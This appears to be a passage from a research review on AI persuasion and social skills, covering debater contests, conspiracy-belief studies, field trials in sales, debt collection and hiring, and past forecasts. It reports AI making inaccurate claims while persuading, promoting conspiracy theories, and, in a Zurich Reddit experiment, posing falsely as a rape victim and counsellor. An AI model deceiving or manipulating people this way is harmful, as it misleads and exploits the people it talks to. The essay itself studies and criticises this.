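Several of the prompts came from psychological theories of persuasion. One was an instruction to use deep canvassing, in which the persuader asks about the listener's experiences and listens without judging. Another was to reframe the issue in terms of the listener's moral values. Both did worse than the basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. The best prompt was an instruction to use facts and evidence, which raised the effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points.

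The models' factual claims were often wrong. The researchers checked 466,769 of them and found that the training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. One possible reason is that a model made to supply more supporting facts runs out of true ones, but the pattern alone doesn't establish this.

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in *Nature* in 2025, Hause Lin and colleagues had such models argue for candidates in conversations with voters before the American, Canadian and Polish national elections of 2024 and 2025. An AI that supported Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. Opposing voters in Canada and Poland shifted by about 10 points. Tadepalli notes that these effects were several times larger than those of typical political advertisements. Advertisements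 are a weak comparison, however, because they last half a minute, can't answer questions, and interrupt what people want to watch.

### Champions, canvassers and a tournament

Hackenburg and colleagues gave machines much stronger opponents in 2026. In their first three experiments, persuaders argued by text for one of ten positions on British policy, in conversations that lasted a median of 14 minutes. The machines were leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, all instructed to use many facts, the approach that had worked best in 2025.

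To find good human persuaders, the researchers first held a tournament in which 1,154 online workers competed over four rounds and 9,475 conversations, and invited roughly the best tenth to face the machines. They also recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the ten issues by vote, did about eight hours of paid research, and could win up to £1,000 on top of a bonus for each conversation. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

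| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Champion debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Expertise clearly helped. The debaters moved people nearly twice as far as ordinary online workers did, but the machines moved them about 13 points.

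An average can hide a few unusually persuasive people, so the researchers also estimated each person's effect in the first two experiments. The highest estimate, for a coached debater, was 9.9 points, about 4 below the AI average. The method pulls each person's estimate towards their group's average, which could hide an unusually persuasive person. Without that adjustment, three of the 318 estimates were significantly above AI, but chance alone would have produced about 16.

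AI led on all ten issues. Its lead was larger among people who initially disagreed with the position and among people who knew less about the issue.

The debaters are the most relevant group for Altman's forecast. If "superhuman" means more persuasive than the best people tested in text conversations with strangers, AI reached that level by 2026. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) uses a much broader definition of persuasion that includes building relationships and inventing new ideologies. It also distinguishes the highest human level, such as Bill Clinton's in face-to-face political discussion, from superhuman persuasion. Nobody has tested a machine against that standard. The order of events in Altman's forecast also can't be confirmed until people agree that some machine has superhuman general intelligence.

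### Coaching the debaters and slowing the machine

Chess and Go players have improved by studying programs that beat them. Hackenburg and colleagues tried the same approach with 43 of the debaters, who spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. The tool let them read the AI's instructions, practise against the AI, and review their old transcripts, annotated with how far each conversation had moved the listener. At any point in a transcript, they could ask what the AI would have said in their place.

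The debaters applied what they learned from the tool, writing messages that were 19% longer and making 54% more checkable claims. But their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could be chance. They trailed the AI in the same experiment by 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 points afterwards.

The researchers also tried handicapping the machine. The debaters had written about 54 words per message and taken about 95 seconds over each, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. In a new condition, software delayed the AI's replies to match the debaters' times, and the prompt told it to write about as much as they did. Models obey such instructions only loosely, so the researchers reset the requested length every day:

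target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

Here E is the average length they wanted, p is the share of the data already collected, and M is the AI's average length so far. Suppose E is 54 words and the AI has averaged 60 over the first 40% of the conversations. The new target is (54 − 24) / 0.6 = 50 words, which would bring the final average back to 54. The slowed AI ended up averaging 55 words and 92 seconds.

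Its lead over the coached debaters vanished completely, from 4.1 points to 0.0.

With no advantage in speed or length, the slowed AI tied with people who had trained for years, prepared for weeks and studied their opponent. It was therefore about as persuasive as some of the best debaters in the world.

One could equally argue that the original contest handicapped the people, who wrote about 34 words a minute, while people talk at about 150. They also could not paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply. The researchers had good reasons for these rules, which kept AI-written text out of the human messages. But a debater who could talk might close much of the gap, so a spoken contest would be the natural next test.

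### Facts or social skill

The slowed AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37. Hackenburg and colleagues think this explains its loss of persuasive power. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no significant further advantage to being an AI.

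Listeners' ratings fit this explanation. When the AI had to slow down, its scores for argument strength and for how much people learned each fell by about 12 points. Its scores for making people feel understood and for being enjoyable to talk to fell by 6 or 7, and it seemed more human than before.

Thirteen groups is a small sample, and the handicap changed the messages' speed, length and number of claims all at once, so long messages that arrived slowly might have done as well as long, fast ones. The study also doesn't show why extra claims help. Each may add a little, or making more of them may raise the chance of hitting on the one argument that matters to the listener. People may also take a long list of arguments as a sign of a strong case without examining any of them.

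*Just the Facts* tested the same explanation by removing one feature at a time from the conversations about conspiracy theories.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief, in points |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| The AI informs but does not try to persuade | 11.6 |
| The AI keeps its replies short | 13.8 |
| Participants know that the AI wants to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Participants believe they are in a debate | 11.9 |
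| The AI may not use evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last version differed from the standard one by more than chance could explain. Without evidence, the AI told more stories and appealed more to empathy, and its effect fell by about two-thirds.

Asking for brevity roughly halved the length of the replies, yet belief fell at least as far as it did with the standard ones. This seems to count against the idea that persuasion depends on sheer volume. But the shortened replies still averaged nearly 200 words, more than three times the length of a debater's message, and contained about two-thirds as many claims as the standard replies. The experiment could also easily have missed a difference of less than 6 points. Perhaps a persuader needs a certain amount of relevant evidence and gains little from more.

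Facts may not fully explain how AI persuades people, even about conspiracy theories. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) reports that AI also reduced belief in theories about very recent events, such as the first attempt to assassinate Donald Trump, when there was no large body of corrective evidence to draw on. When more was known about the attacker, as after the killing of Charlie Kirk, the AI relied heavily on that information.

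AI models also tend to rely on argument when nobody has asked them to persuade. Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, simulated 6,000 conversations on subjects such as politics and mental health and compared the models' replies with popular Reddit comments on the same questions. Appeals to logic appeared in 69% of the AI's turns and 23% of the human comments. People relied more than the models did on negative emotions and on the experience of people like themselves. Because the users were simulated, the study could not test whether the replies changed anyone's opinion.

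For 71% of their conversations, human persuaders in the 2026 contests said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values, or open questions and listening than on facts. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the others, and AI led them by 6.0 points.

In 2003, Autor, Levy and Murnane classed persuasion as nonroutine because nobody could write down how a salesman reads a customer. The machines of 2026 mostly did not need to read people, because they could change minds on policy with facts. This still counts as persuasion under O\*NET's definition, which is based on the result. But their success is much weaker evidence about whether machines can read people than the forecasters of 2003 or 2013 would have assumed.

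Some responsiveness does seem to help. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that a conversation was more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5. In *Just the Facts*, one message tailored to the participant's own reasons had an estimated 79% of the effect of a full conversation. Answering a person's objection takes some understanding of what she thinks, but this is much easier when she has just typed the objection.

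### Arguing back and trusting the machine

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the AI's long, rapid messages may also have persuaded people by leaving them less opportunity to evaluate its claims and argue back than shorter, slower human messages did. Psychologists generally expect opinions formed with little thought to fade sooner. But the AI's effects did not fade faster than the human ones, so lack of scrutiny is at best part of the explanation.

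Trust in AI makes people somewhat easier to persuade but isn't essential. Costello and colleagues pooled three of their experiments on conspiracy theories and found that, even among people with fairly low trust in AI, belief fell 10.7 points more than in the control group. Dolan (2025), in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, describes a study in which the effect did not depend on whether participants thought they were talking to a machine or a human expert.

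A conversation can also create trust where it isn't deserved. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) recruited 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and instructed AI to argue for or against it. The AI could substantially raise belief as well as lower it. Participants it had argued into a conspiracy theory found it more informative and collaborative than those it had argued out of one did, and afterwards reported more trust in AI.

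A later correction reversed the damage, and telling the AI to use only accurate information made it far less effective at promoting conspiracy theories. GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them.

People in the 2026 policy contests were equally poor at noticing falsehoods. Whether listeners thought a persuader had made things up had almost no relationship to the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect, from manipulation, which deceives them. That distinction depends on people being able to inspect the reasons, and someone who receives 37 claims in 15 minutes is unlikely to check them all, even if they could in theory.

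### Asking for money

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) tested whether AI could get people to sign real petitions and donate money. Hackenburg and colleagues summarise that research as showing that conversations packed with information, their own favoured method, moved attitudes well but were less effective at producing political action.

For the fourth experiment, the researchers therefore gave Claude Opus 4.6 different instructions, telling it to explain what an individual donation to Save the Children would concretely achieve. Its opponents were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. After the conversation, each participant could give away any part of a £1 bonus.

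People who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more on average than people who had chatted about something neutral, and those who talked to Claude gave 21.3 pence more. Claude persuaded more people to give, and its donors gave larger amounts. Participants rated it higher than the canvassers on empathy and on all seven techniques the researchers asked about, from stirring emotion to helping people plan how they would give. These ratings are poor evidence of what Claude did differently, because people who have just decided to donate may praise everything about whoever asked them.

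The canvassers' defeat is only weak evidence against the 2013 forecast, because their work resembles telemarketing, which Frey and Osborne expected machines to take over. The debaters' defeat is harder to reconcile with the forecast, although debating isn't an occupation and arguing with a stranger by text is only a small part of what a public relations specialist or a sales manager does.

### What the experiments leave out

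The canvassers were probably working in an unfamiliar setting. Most of their 10,000 conversations presumably took place in person, where a canvasser can smile, wait, or notice that someone is about to walk away. It is uncertain whether meeting in person would have changed the result. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research that found video political messages only slightly more persuasive than text, and another experiment in which skilled, non-judgemental listening over video added nothing.

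The listeners were unusually patient. They had volunteered for a study, were paid about £12 an hour, and sat through a conversation of 10 or 14 minutes with a stranger who wanted something from them. Tadepalli and Linch doubt that AI's success in such experiments carries over to the outside world, where most people can just end the conversation. People also part more easily with £1 they have just received for filling in a survey than with a monthly payment from their bank account.

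The effects also wore off. In 2025, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, 2,782 participants in the expert contests replied to a follow-up. Among them, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. The donors received another £1 about four and a half months after the first, and neither Claude nor the canvassers had any detectable influence on what they did with it.

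A single conversation with a person or a machine may therefore have very little effect by the following year. Nobody has yet tested whether repeated conversations would make the change last, and people who use a chatbot every day have many of them. But the human persuaders in these experiments were all strangers to their listeners. Friends, family doctors and colleagues also have repeated conversations, and they start with trust that the debaters had no time to earn.

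## Work outside the laboratory and the revised predictions, 2019 to 2026

Frey and Osborne had included long-term relationships in their forecast well before these contests. In September 2023, ten months after the release of ChatGPT, they reassessed which of the bottlenecks to automation in their 2013 paper still held.

### Predictions after ChatGPT

Frey (2023) gave a new rule of thumb in *Generative AI has potential to disrupt labour markets*, an Oxford Internet Institute announcement. If people can do a task remotely, a machine may be able to take it over, and the more transactional a relationship is, the easier it is to automate. Frey expected long-standing relationships that benefit from meeting in person to stay human "without major leaps" in the technology.

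By this rule, handling a call about a late parcel is exposed to automation, while the work of a patient's family doctor of twenty years is safe. It is unclear how the rule applies to mixed cases, such as a therapist who has seen the same patient by video every week for three years.

In *Jobs will be automated, but not because of the latest Generative AI*, Frey and Osborne (2023) explained why they expected no quick breakthrough. Language models had already read much of the internet, so their training data could not grow much further. Many people expected progress in computer chips to slow around 2025, and training used a great deal of energy. They also thought a model trained on the whole internet would write like the average text on it.

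Models still kept improving, and the prediction that their output would be average has failed for persuasion. The models that Hackenburg and colleagues tested were more persuasive than champion debaters. Post-training helps explain this, because it moves a model away from the typical replies in its training text.

Their argument about bodies has lasted better. Meyer (2023), in *‘Generative AI is not yet an automation technology’*, quotes the line "LLMs don't have bodies" from their working paper. They argued that if AI writes everybody's love letters, the first date will matter more. Autor, Levy and Murnane's equation likewise implies that cheap machines raise the value of whatever machines can't do. Frey told Meyer that he did not expect the bottlenecks to last indefinitely.

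Other forecasters were less cautious about empathy. The World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs Report 2025* (2025) stated that empathy and active listening "currently show no substitution potential". This rating came from GPT-4o's assessment of its own abilities. Indeed Hiring Lab (2025), which devised the method, had the model rate more than 2,800 skills based on its theoretical knowledge of each skill, its ability to solve problems that required the skill, and whether the skill required physical presence.

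The exercise did not compare GPT-4o's replies with a person's. By then, readers who did not know who had written each reply had been rating chatbots' written replies above doctors' for almost two years. A model asked whether it can replace human empathy will probably repeat what people have written on the subject, so its answer is more a summary of old opinions than a measurement of its ability.

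Isabella Loaiza and Roberto Rigobon of the MIT Sloan School of Management proposed a framework called EPOCH, which stands for empathy, presence, opinion, creativity and hope. In a press release, MIT Sloan (2025) called these "uniquely human capabilities that AI cannot recreate". Loaiza and Rigobon started from the statistical weaknesses of AI, which performs poorly when data are scarce or biased, when a case lies far from its training data, or when a decision involves a moral dilemma. They then asked which abilities people use in such situations.

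That reasoning suits decisions with no precedent, such as founding a movement against the prevailing opinion, better than it suits empathy, because bereavement and divorce are among the subjects people have written about most. For empathy, MIT Sloan's *These human capabilities complement AI's shortcomings* gives a different reason, that AI may detect an emotion but only people can share it. This is an in-principle claim, like Kai-Fu Lee's about love. Rigobon's June 2026 slides (MIT Sloan, 2026) still describe the five capabilities as human but add that they are "not necessarily universally good".

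The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published a more careful assessment in 2025. Its experts rated AI on scales from 1, for abilities machines have long had, to 5, for everything people can do. They put social interaction at level 2 as of November 2024. To reach a level, a system must reliably show most of the abilities described there, so a machine that writes excellent condolences but often misses a change in someone's voice could stay at a low level. The low rating is compatible with the high scores in the empathy experiments because those experiments measured only one ability. In a separate post, the OECD said that current AI was unlikely to affect jobs requiring abilities at level 4.

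### Whether the goalposts moved

In 2013, Frey and Osborne wrote that computers struggled even with conversation by text, which implied that face-to-face conversation was harder still. A critic could object that when machines learned to converse by text, Frey and Osborne lost this evidence but kept their conclusion, giving physical presence as the new reason. The O\*NET entries they had used for persuasion and negotiation do not require people to be in the same room. Public relations specialists, their own example of a job that social intelligence protects, also do much of their work in writing, which the 2023 rule treats as exposed.

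Defenders of Frey and Osborne can point out that the 2023 rule fits both ends of their 2013 ranking. In 2013 they labelled clergy, nurses and childcare workers as safe, and all of these mostly work in person with people they come to know. They put telemarketers, whose work is remote and transactional, at the top of the list for automation. Defenders can also argue that Frey and Osborne were right to revise their forecast, since they had acknowledged "meaningful progress" on social interaction.

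The job forecasts hardly changed, while the skill claim supporting them became much narrower. That is fine as long as the 2013 claim is still judged on its original wording. Frey came close to using the narrower claim to vindicate the older one when he said that the bottlenecks to automating social tasks "persist".

The new claim is harder to score than the old one. Its only deadline is "the foreseeable future", and its exception for major breakthroughs might cover any machine that proved it wrong. But the part about remote work can be checked now, because companies have used machines for phone calls.

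### Selling loans

In *Machines versus Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company to receive a highly structured telephone sales call from either a chatbot or a human worker. When customers were not told that the caller was a machine, the chatbot sold as well as proficient workers and four times as well as inexperienced ones.

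When the chatbot identified itself as a machine before the conversation, purchases fell by about 80%, from four times a beginner's sales to about 0.8 times. Customers also thought it was less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although its competence had not changed. The effect was smaller when the chatbot identified itself later in the call, and among customers who had used AI before.

The machine followed a script to sell a product, so its success fits the 2013 forecast about telemarketers. The penalty may be a different size now that far more people have used AI.

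### Collecting debts

Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, studied a harder request, asking people to repay overdue debt. A Chinese consumer lender had both people and AI telephone borrowers who had missed a payment. The researchers measured how much of the overdue amount each kind of caller recovered, counting later payments as worth slightly less.

The company left debts of up to 300 yuan (about $42) with the AI and passed larger ones to people by the sixth day. Borrowers who owe 299 yuan are much like those who owe 301, so a sudden difference in repayment at that threshold probably comes from the caller. Repayment was 9 percentage points lower with the AI after a month and still about 5 points lower after a year. The gap was smallest for borrowers with good credit, who perhaps needed only a reminder.

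In a randomised experiment on larger debts, the company had people handle half of the cases from the start and had the AI call the other borrowers for four days before people took over. By the fifth day after the due date, the AI was 12 points behind. Human callers closed most of the gap within days, but 0.7 points remained after a year. Borrowers the AI had called were also 1 to 2 points more likely to be late with each of their next twelve payments.

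The most surprising result is that the damage lasted. Repayment also started lower when borrowers received their first call on a weekend or from an inexperienced person, but it recovered within days. Choi and colleagues concluded that contact by AI may be unusually harmful, though they acknowledged that an equally ineffective person might have done the same harm.

Human callers phoned more often, and for part of the period they were more likely to call the borrower's parents or colleagues. Neither difference explains the whole gap. After April 2022, when the company stopped all calls to parents and colleagues before the fifth day, the AI was still 9.4 points behind on the fourth day.

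Promises seem to account for some of the rest. Borrowers who answered the AI were 21 points less likely to promise repayment, and a promise to a machine also appears to bind people less. Borrowers who made a promise to the AI were 13 points more likely to pay by the end of the day than those who didn't, compared with 25 points for borrowers who spoke to a person. The comparison is imperfect because people who make promises differ from people who don't, and human callers also counted promises to pay the next day.

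Choi and colleagues suggested that humans may remain better at persuading people to make sacrifices. Their evidence can't support a forecast about current machines, because the AI they studied was closer to a telephone menu that understands speech than to a language model of 2026. It sorted borrowers' answers into seven categories, replied from a script, and spoke in an obviously synthetic voice.

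### Interviewing job applicants

*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) tested a more modern machine, a voice agent that ran on a large language model. A recruitment firm in the Philippines randomly assigned 67,056 applications for customer service jobs to a human interviewer, the AI agent, or a choice between the two. The agent told applicants at the start of the call that it was an AI. It followed the same guide as the human recruiters, who covered up to 14 topics in 10 to 20 minutes and chose their own follow-up questions. A human recruiter reviewed every interview and decided whether to make an offer.

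When asked to predict the results, 61% of the firm's recruiters thought the AI's interviews would be lower in quality, and only 15% thought its applicants would receive more offers.

| Outcome | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Interviews that covered the required ground | 39% | 42% |
| Surveyed applicants who reported discrimination by gender | 5.98% | 3.30% |

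Applicants whom the AI had interviewed were also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to stay for at least a month. Among applicants who accepted an offer, those the AI had interviewed were 6% more likely to start and 6% more likely to be there a month later. Recruiters knew which interviews the AI had conducted and may have judged those applicants more leniently, but if they had only lowered their standards, the extra recruits should have been less likely to start and stay.

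The recruiters' forecast about interview quality was a prediction about the AI's skill by people who do the work, and it was wrong. Most applicants were also willing to be interviewed by the AI. Given the choice, 78% picked it, although people with lower test scores were more likely to do so, and the AI itself offered the choice to applicants who did not answer the invitation in time. Of those assigned to the AI, 5% ended the interview because they were unwilling to talk to an AI.

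*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of recruitment systems, points out that the result covers one firm, one country and one kind of job. After the study ended, Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory post at the firm. A longer interview may put more people off. In *Better Together* (2025), a pair of experiments on AI-assisted recruitment, only 1,108 of 4,323 applicants completed an AI interview that took 30 to 40 minutes, though some would presumably have skipped a human interview of that length too.

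### Why the results differ

| | Sales calls | Debt collection | Job interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | Structured calls | Scripted caller, 2021 to 2022 | Voice agent using a language model, 2025 |
| Whether people knew | Varied at random | Obvious from the voice | Told at the start |
| What the machine wanted | A purchase | Repayment of an overdue debt | Information |
| Result for the machine | Level with proficient workers, until it identified itself | Well behind people | Slightly ahead of people |

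Disclosure can't explain the pattern by itself, because the interviewer announced that it was an AI and still did well. People's incentives seem to matter more. An applicant wants the job and so has good reason to keep talking, while a borrower is being asked to pay and can avoid it by hanging up.

Debt also involves shame, which a machine may be poor at provoking. Help Net Security's *Consumers feel less judged by AI debt collectors* describes a study in 11 European countries in which people reacted to scripted calls from a person or an AI, and felt less judged by the AI. That is pleasant for the borrower, but it may be one reason the lender recovers less money.

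In interviewing, by contrast, consistency helps. In a later version of *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) attribute the AI's success to "controlled variance", meaning that it ran its interviews more consistently than recruiters did while still responding to each applicant. If one recruiter asks about gaps in employment and another forgets, their reports are hard to compare. A firm with dozens of recruiters gains from removing such differences even if its best recruiter is better than the machine. Jabarian and Henkel also found no fall in the productivity of the people hired. Their results may not extend to the recorded interviews examined in *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026), where applicants submit answers online and no interviewer responds to them.

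People can even be easier to persuade when they know they are talking to a machine. In experiments described in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), a language model argued with participants about questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Participants who were told they were talking to a machine argued back less and changed their minds more than those who believed they were talking to a person, apparently because they saw little point in trying to persuade a machine.

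This is compatible with the debt results if people feel both less resistance and less obligation when dealing with a machine. They give up nothing by changing their minds about exercise, so only resistance matters there, while whether they pay an overdue debt depends heavily on obligation. The three workplace experiments can't confirm this, because they also used machines of different generations in different countries. Having a current language model with a natural voice collect the same debts would be a much better test.

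### The search for persuasion in the wild

After the American midterm elections of November 2026, Tadepalli found very little evidence of the political effects one might expect if machines can out-argue champion debaters. Campaigns had spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans did about 90% of the spending but lost badly, and polls had underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

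Those advertisements are weak evidence about this skill, because the machines' large advantage over people appeared in conversations rather than in advertisements. Many other things affect an election, so a small benefit from the advertisements could be hard to detect.

The campaigns that used chatbots to exchange text messages with voters came closer to the experiments. One reported that 1.7% of the voters it contacted replied, and that between 10% and 20% of those stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. The average effect on everyone contacted is

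average shift = share who listen × shift among those who listen

If everyone who replied moved by 10 points on a 100-point scale, about as far as people moved in the large British experiments, the average shift among all the voters contacted would be 0.017 × 10 = 0.17 points. No election poll could detect a shift that small, so polls could not distinguish a very persuasive machine from a mediocre one.

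Simon argues that getting people's attention is the main obstacle and calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that a language model could win over a voter for $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for ordinary campaign methods. The saving would be useful but limited, because a campaign would still have to find people willing to listen, even though the conversations themselves cost almost nothing.

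Linch is more sceptical about the skill itself and places AI between the median person and the median professional. He gives more weight to his impression of real-world effects than to the experiments, and he defines persuasion broadly enough to include getting people's attention. By that definition, the low response to chatbots is partly a failure of skill. A good canvasser can keep a stranger talking at the door, and a machine that performs well only once somebody has agreed to talk lacks that ability. The comparison is incomplete, though, because it isn't clear how many of the same voters would have answered a text from a person.

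The best field evidence against the view that machines have weak social skills comes from an experiment in which researchers in Zurich secretly had GPT-4o post on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. According to Linch, its accounts were more persuasive than about 98% of the forum's users. The accounts also falsely posed as a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, among others, which makes the result hard to compare with honest persuasion. The experiment was indefensible, because the users were deceived and had not agreed to take part. But it took place in a real setting, whose one important resemblance to the laboratory was that people had come wanting an argument.

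Slow adoption probably also plays a part. Tadepalli found only a few campaigns using conversational chatbots. He also describes OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations that used its models. None of the five operations in it scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread, and some had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. The report dates from 2024, when models were much weaker than they are now, but better writing would not have given those accounts an audience. The UK AI Security Institute also reports little evidence so far of large-scale malicious persuasion using conversational AI.

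AI may also have effects that nobody is measuring. Tadepalli deliberately limited his search to politics and social media, which leaves out people who ask a chatbot what to buy, whom to trust, or whether a policy is fair. These users start the conversation themselves, so the chatbot doesn't have to win their attention. Tomaino began his research by asking whether people could adopt AI's biases, and his participants' reluctance to argue suggests one way they could. This kind of influence would not appear as a late swing to one party. To detect it, researchers could randomly give people different chatbots for several months and compare their opinions. Until someone does, the possibility of such effects is a reason to be less certain, but it is not evidence that they exist.

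Of the four explanations, a shortage of willing listeners fits the evidence best. It explains both the failure of the campaign texts and the success on Reddit, while weak skill explains only the failure. It also means that Tadepalli's evidence is much stronger against large political effects than against the experiments.

### What employment can show

The replacement claims have held up better than the skill claims so far. Loaiza and Rigobon grouped nearly 19,000 work tasks into 750 clusters, scored each cluster for the EPOCH capabilities, and compared the scores with changes in American employment between 2016 and 2024. Higher scores in all five groups of capabilities were associated with employment growth, most strongly for hope, followed by opinion. Their examples of high-scoring occupations include clinical and counselling psychologists, childcare providers and public relations specialists.

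This mildly supports the forecast that such jobs would survive. An association across hundreds of occupations could hide a fall in any one of these three, and ChatGPT was available for only about the last two of the eight years. The World Economic Forum expects considerable growth for nurses, social workers and counsellors by 2030, but that is another forecast, so it can't be used to check the earlier ones.

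Even perfect job counts would not show whether machines have social and emotional skills, because rising demand or licensing laws can protect a job whether or not machines have them. The OECD (2026) says its measure of each occupation's exposure to AI similarly cannot predict actual effects without information about adoption, regulation and social choice. Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* reports that, on this measure, sales occupations have some of the smallest gaps between what the work requires and what AI can do, while jobs that rely more on social interaction generally have larger gaps.

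The field experiments include a case of each kind of mismatch. The Chinese lender used an AI to collect its smallest debts, even though the AI collected less than people did, because those debts were not worth much of a person's time. In the Philippines, the AI matched recruiters at interviewing, but people still made every hiring decision, and eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that they took about twice as long to review the AI's interviews as their own. An employer using the AI might therefore need as many recruiters as before.

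Records of human performance can mislead in the same way. After the lender upgraded its AI in 2021, the AI collected about 3 points more in the first days, which left the human callers with more difficult borrowers. On the day the callers took over, they collected about 3 points less than before the upgrade. Anyone looking only at their results would have concluded that they had become less persuasive.

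## What the record teaches about forecasting limits

Both enthusiasts and sceptics have misjudged machines' social skills, but several of the sceptics' claims still hold. Two of the eleven claims below are optimistic.

| Date | Claim | Kind | Deadline | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | Turing: interrogators will identify a machine no more than 70% of the time after five minutes | Optimistic forecast of a skill | About 2000 | Failed, though machines did it in the 2020s |
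| 1966 | Colby and colleagues: a computer could handle several hundred therapy patients an hour | Optimistic forecast of a service | None given; twenty years allowed | Failed |
| 1972 | Dreyfus: programs made of facts and rules will not understand situations as people do | Skill claim | None | Holding |
| 1976 | Weizenbaum: no computer can confront human problems in human terms | In-principle claim | None | Too vague to score |
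| 2002 | Kapor: no machine will pass a two-hour Turing test | Skill claim | End of 2029 | Not yet due |
| 2013 | Frey and Osborne: machines will not match people at persuasion | Skill claim | 2023 to 2033 | Failed for arguing with strangers by text; otherwise holding |
| 2013 | Frey and Osborne: machines will not match people at negotiation | Skill claim | 2023 to 2033 | Holding |
| 2013 | Frey and Osborne: therapists, mediators and similar workers will keep their jobs | Replacement claim | 2023 to 2033 | Holding |
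| 2019 | Topol Review: AI cannot replicate empathy and compassion | Skill claim | None | Failed for written replies; holding in person |
| 2021 | Montemayor and colleagues: a machine cannot give patients the clinical benefits of a doctor's empathy | Skill claim | None | Holding |
| 2025 | Recruiters in the Philippines: AI will conduct worse job interviews than they do | Skill claim | End of the trial | Failed |

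Of the nine claims that machines would fall short, only the recruiters' was completely wrong, and it was a narrow prediction about one task at one firm. Two others were wrong about written exchanges but not about face-to-face ones. The verdict on persuasion takes some judgement, because Frey and Osborne were thinking of workers such as public relations specialists, whom nobody has tested against a machine. Champion debaters are probably harder to beat in a written argument than those workers, so it seems fair to count the debaters' defeat against the prediction.

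The claims that hold don't all deserve the same confidence. Dreyfus was right about programs made of facts and rules, but engineers have since built conversational machines another way, so his success is weak evidence about the new ones. The claims about negotiation and about a doctor's empathy hold mostly for lack of tests. American employment figures up to 2024 give the claim about jobs better support, though language models had been widely available for only about two years by then.

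### Four mistakes

Turing complained in 1950 that people judged all possible machines by the ones they had seen. Frey and Osborne did this in 2013, when they cited Loebner Prize chatbots as evidence about the next decade or two. They arguably did it again in 2023, when they expected language models to write like the average text on the internet.

Evidence about current machines is still the best guide to next year's machines, but it becomes less reliable for later deadlines because there is more time for somebody to build a different kind of machine. A forecaster can allow for this by asking whether each reason for a prediction would still apply to a machine that worked differently. The Loebner results would not, but the argument that a program without a body cannot wash a patient would.

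A second mistake involves what economists call Polanyi's paradox, that people can do many things they cannot explain. Autor, Levy and Murnane had good reason in 2003 to think that nobody could program a machine to persuade, but any reader who concluded that a machine could not learn to persuade from examples was wrong.

The writer Robert Wright made the same assumption about language in 1983. In a Fortune (2026) excerpt from his book, he recalls thinking that somebody would have to deliberately build the connection between words and their meanings into a machine. Today's language models begin training with nothing like a dictionary and still learn to handle meaning well. Wright quotes a 2018 lecture in which Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that such a system has plenty of linguistic knowledge but "it wasn't put in by people".

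Models learned to console people in the same way, but only because the examples existed. Mediators usually meet the parties in private and leave few transcripts, and almost nobody has recorded how an experienced nurse touches a frightened patient. A forecaster would therefore do better to ask whether people have left enough records of a skill, and whether anyone can tell good work from bad, than whether anyone can write down the rules. The supply of records can also change quickly, since a company that wants them can start making them.

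The third mistake is to assume that a machine needs the inner state that produces a skill in people. Sympathy often leads people to say comforting words, but an actor can weep on stage without feeling grief. Weizenbaum thought that a therapist without empathy could not help anybody, but patients who used the chatbot Therabot improved more than those on the waiting list.

Weizenbaum's assumption was sensible before anyone had tested it. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) discuss Searle's argument that a program following formal rules has no consciousness. They imagine two projects, one building AI from algorithms and the other modifying human brains. Anyone who accepts Searle's argument should think the second project more likely to produce something that seems conscious, because it is easier to seem conscious when one is. By the same reasoning, it is easier to sound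 sympathetic when one feels sympathy, so a machine's lack of feeling was some evidence that it would console people badly. For short written replies, the blind ratings are now much stronger evidence.

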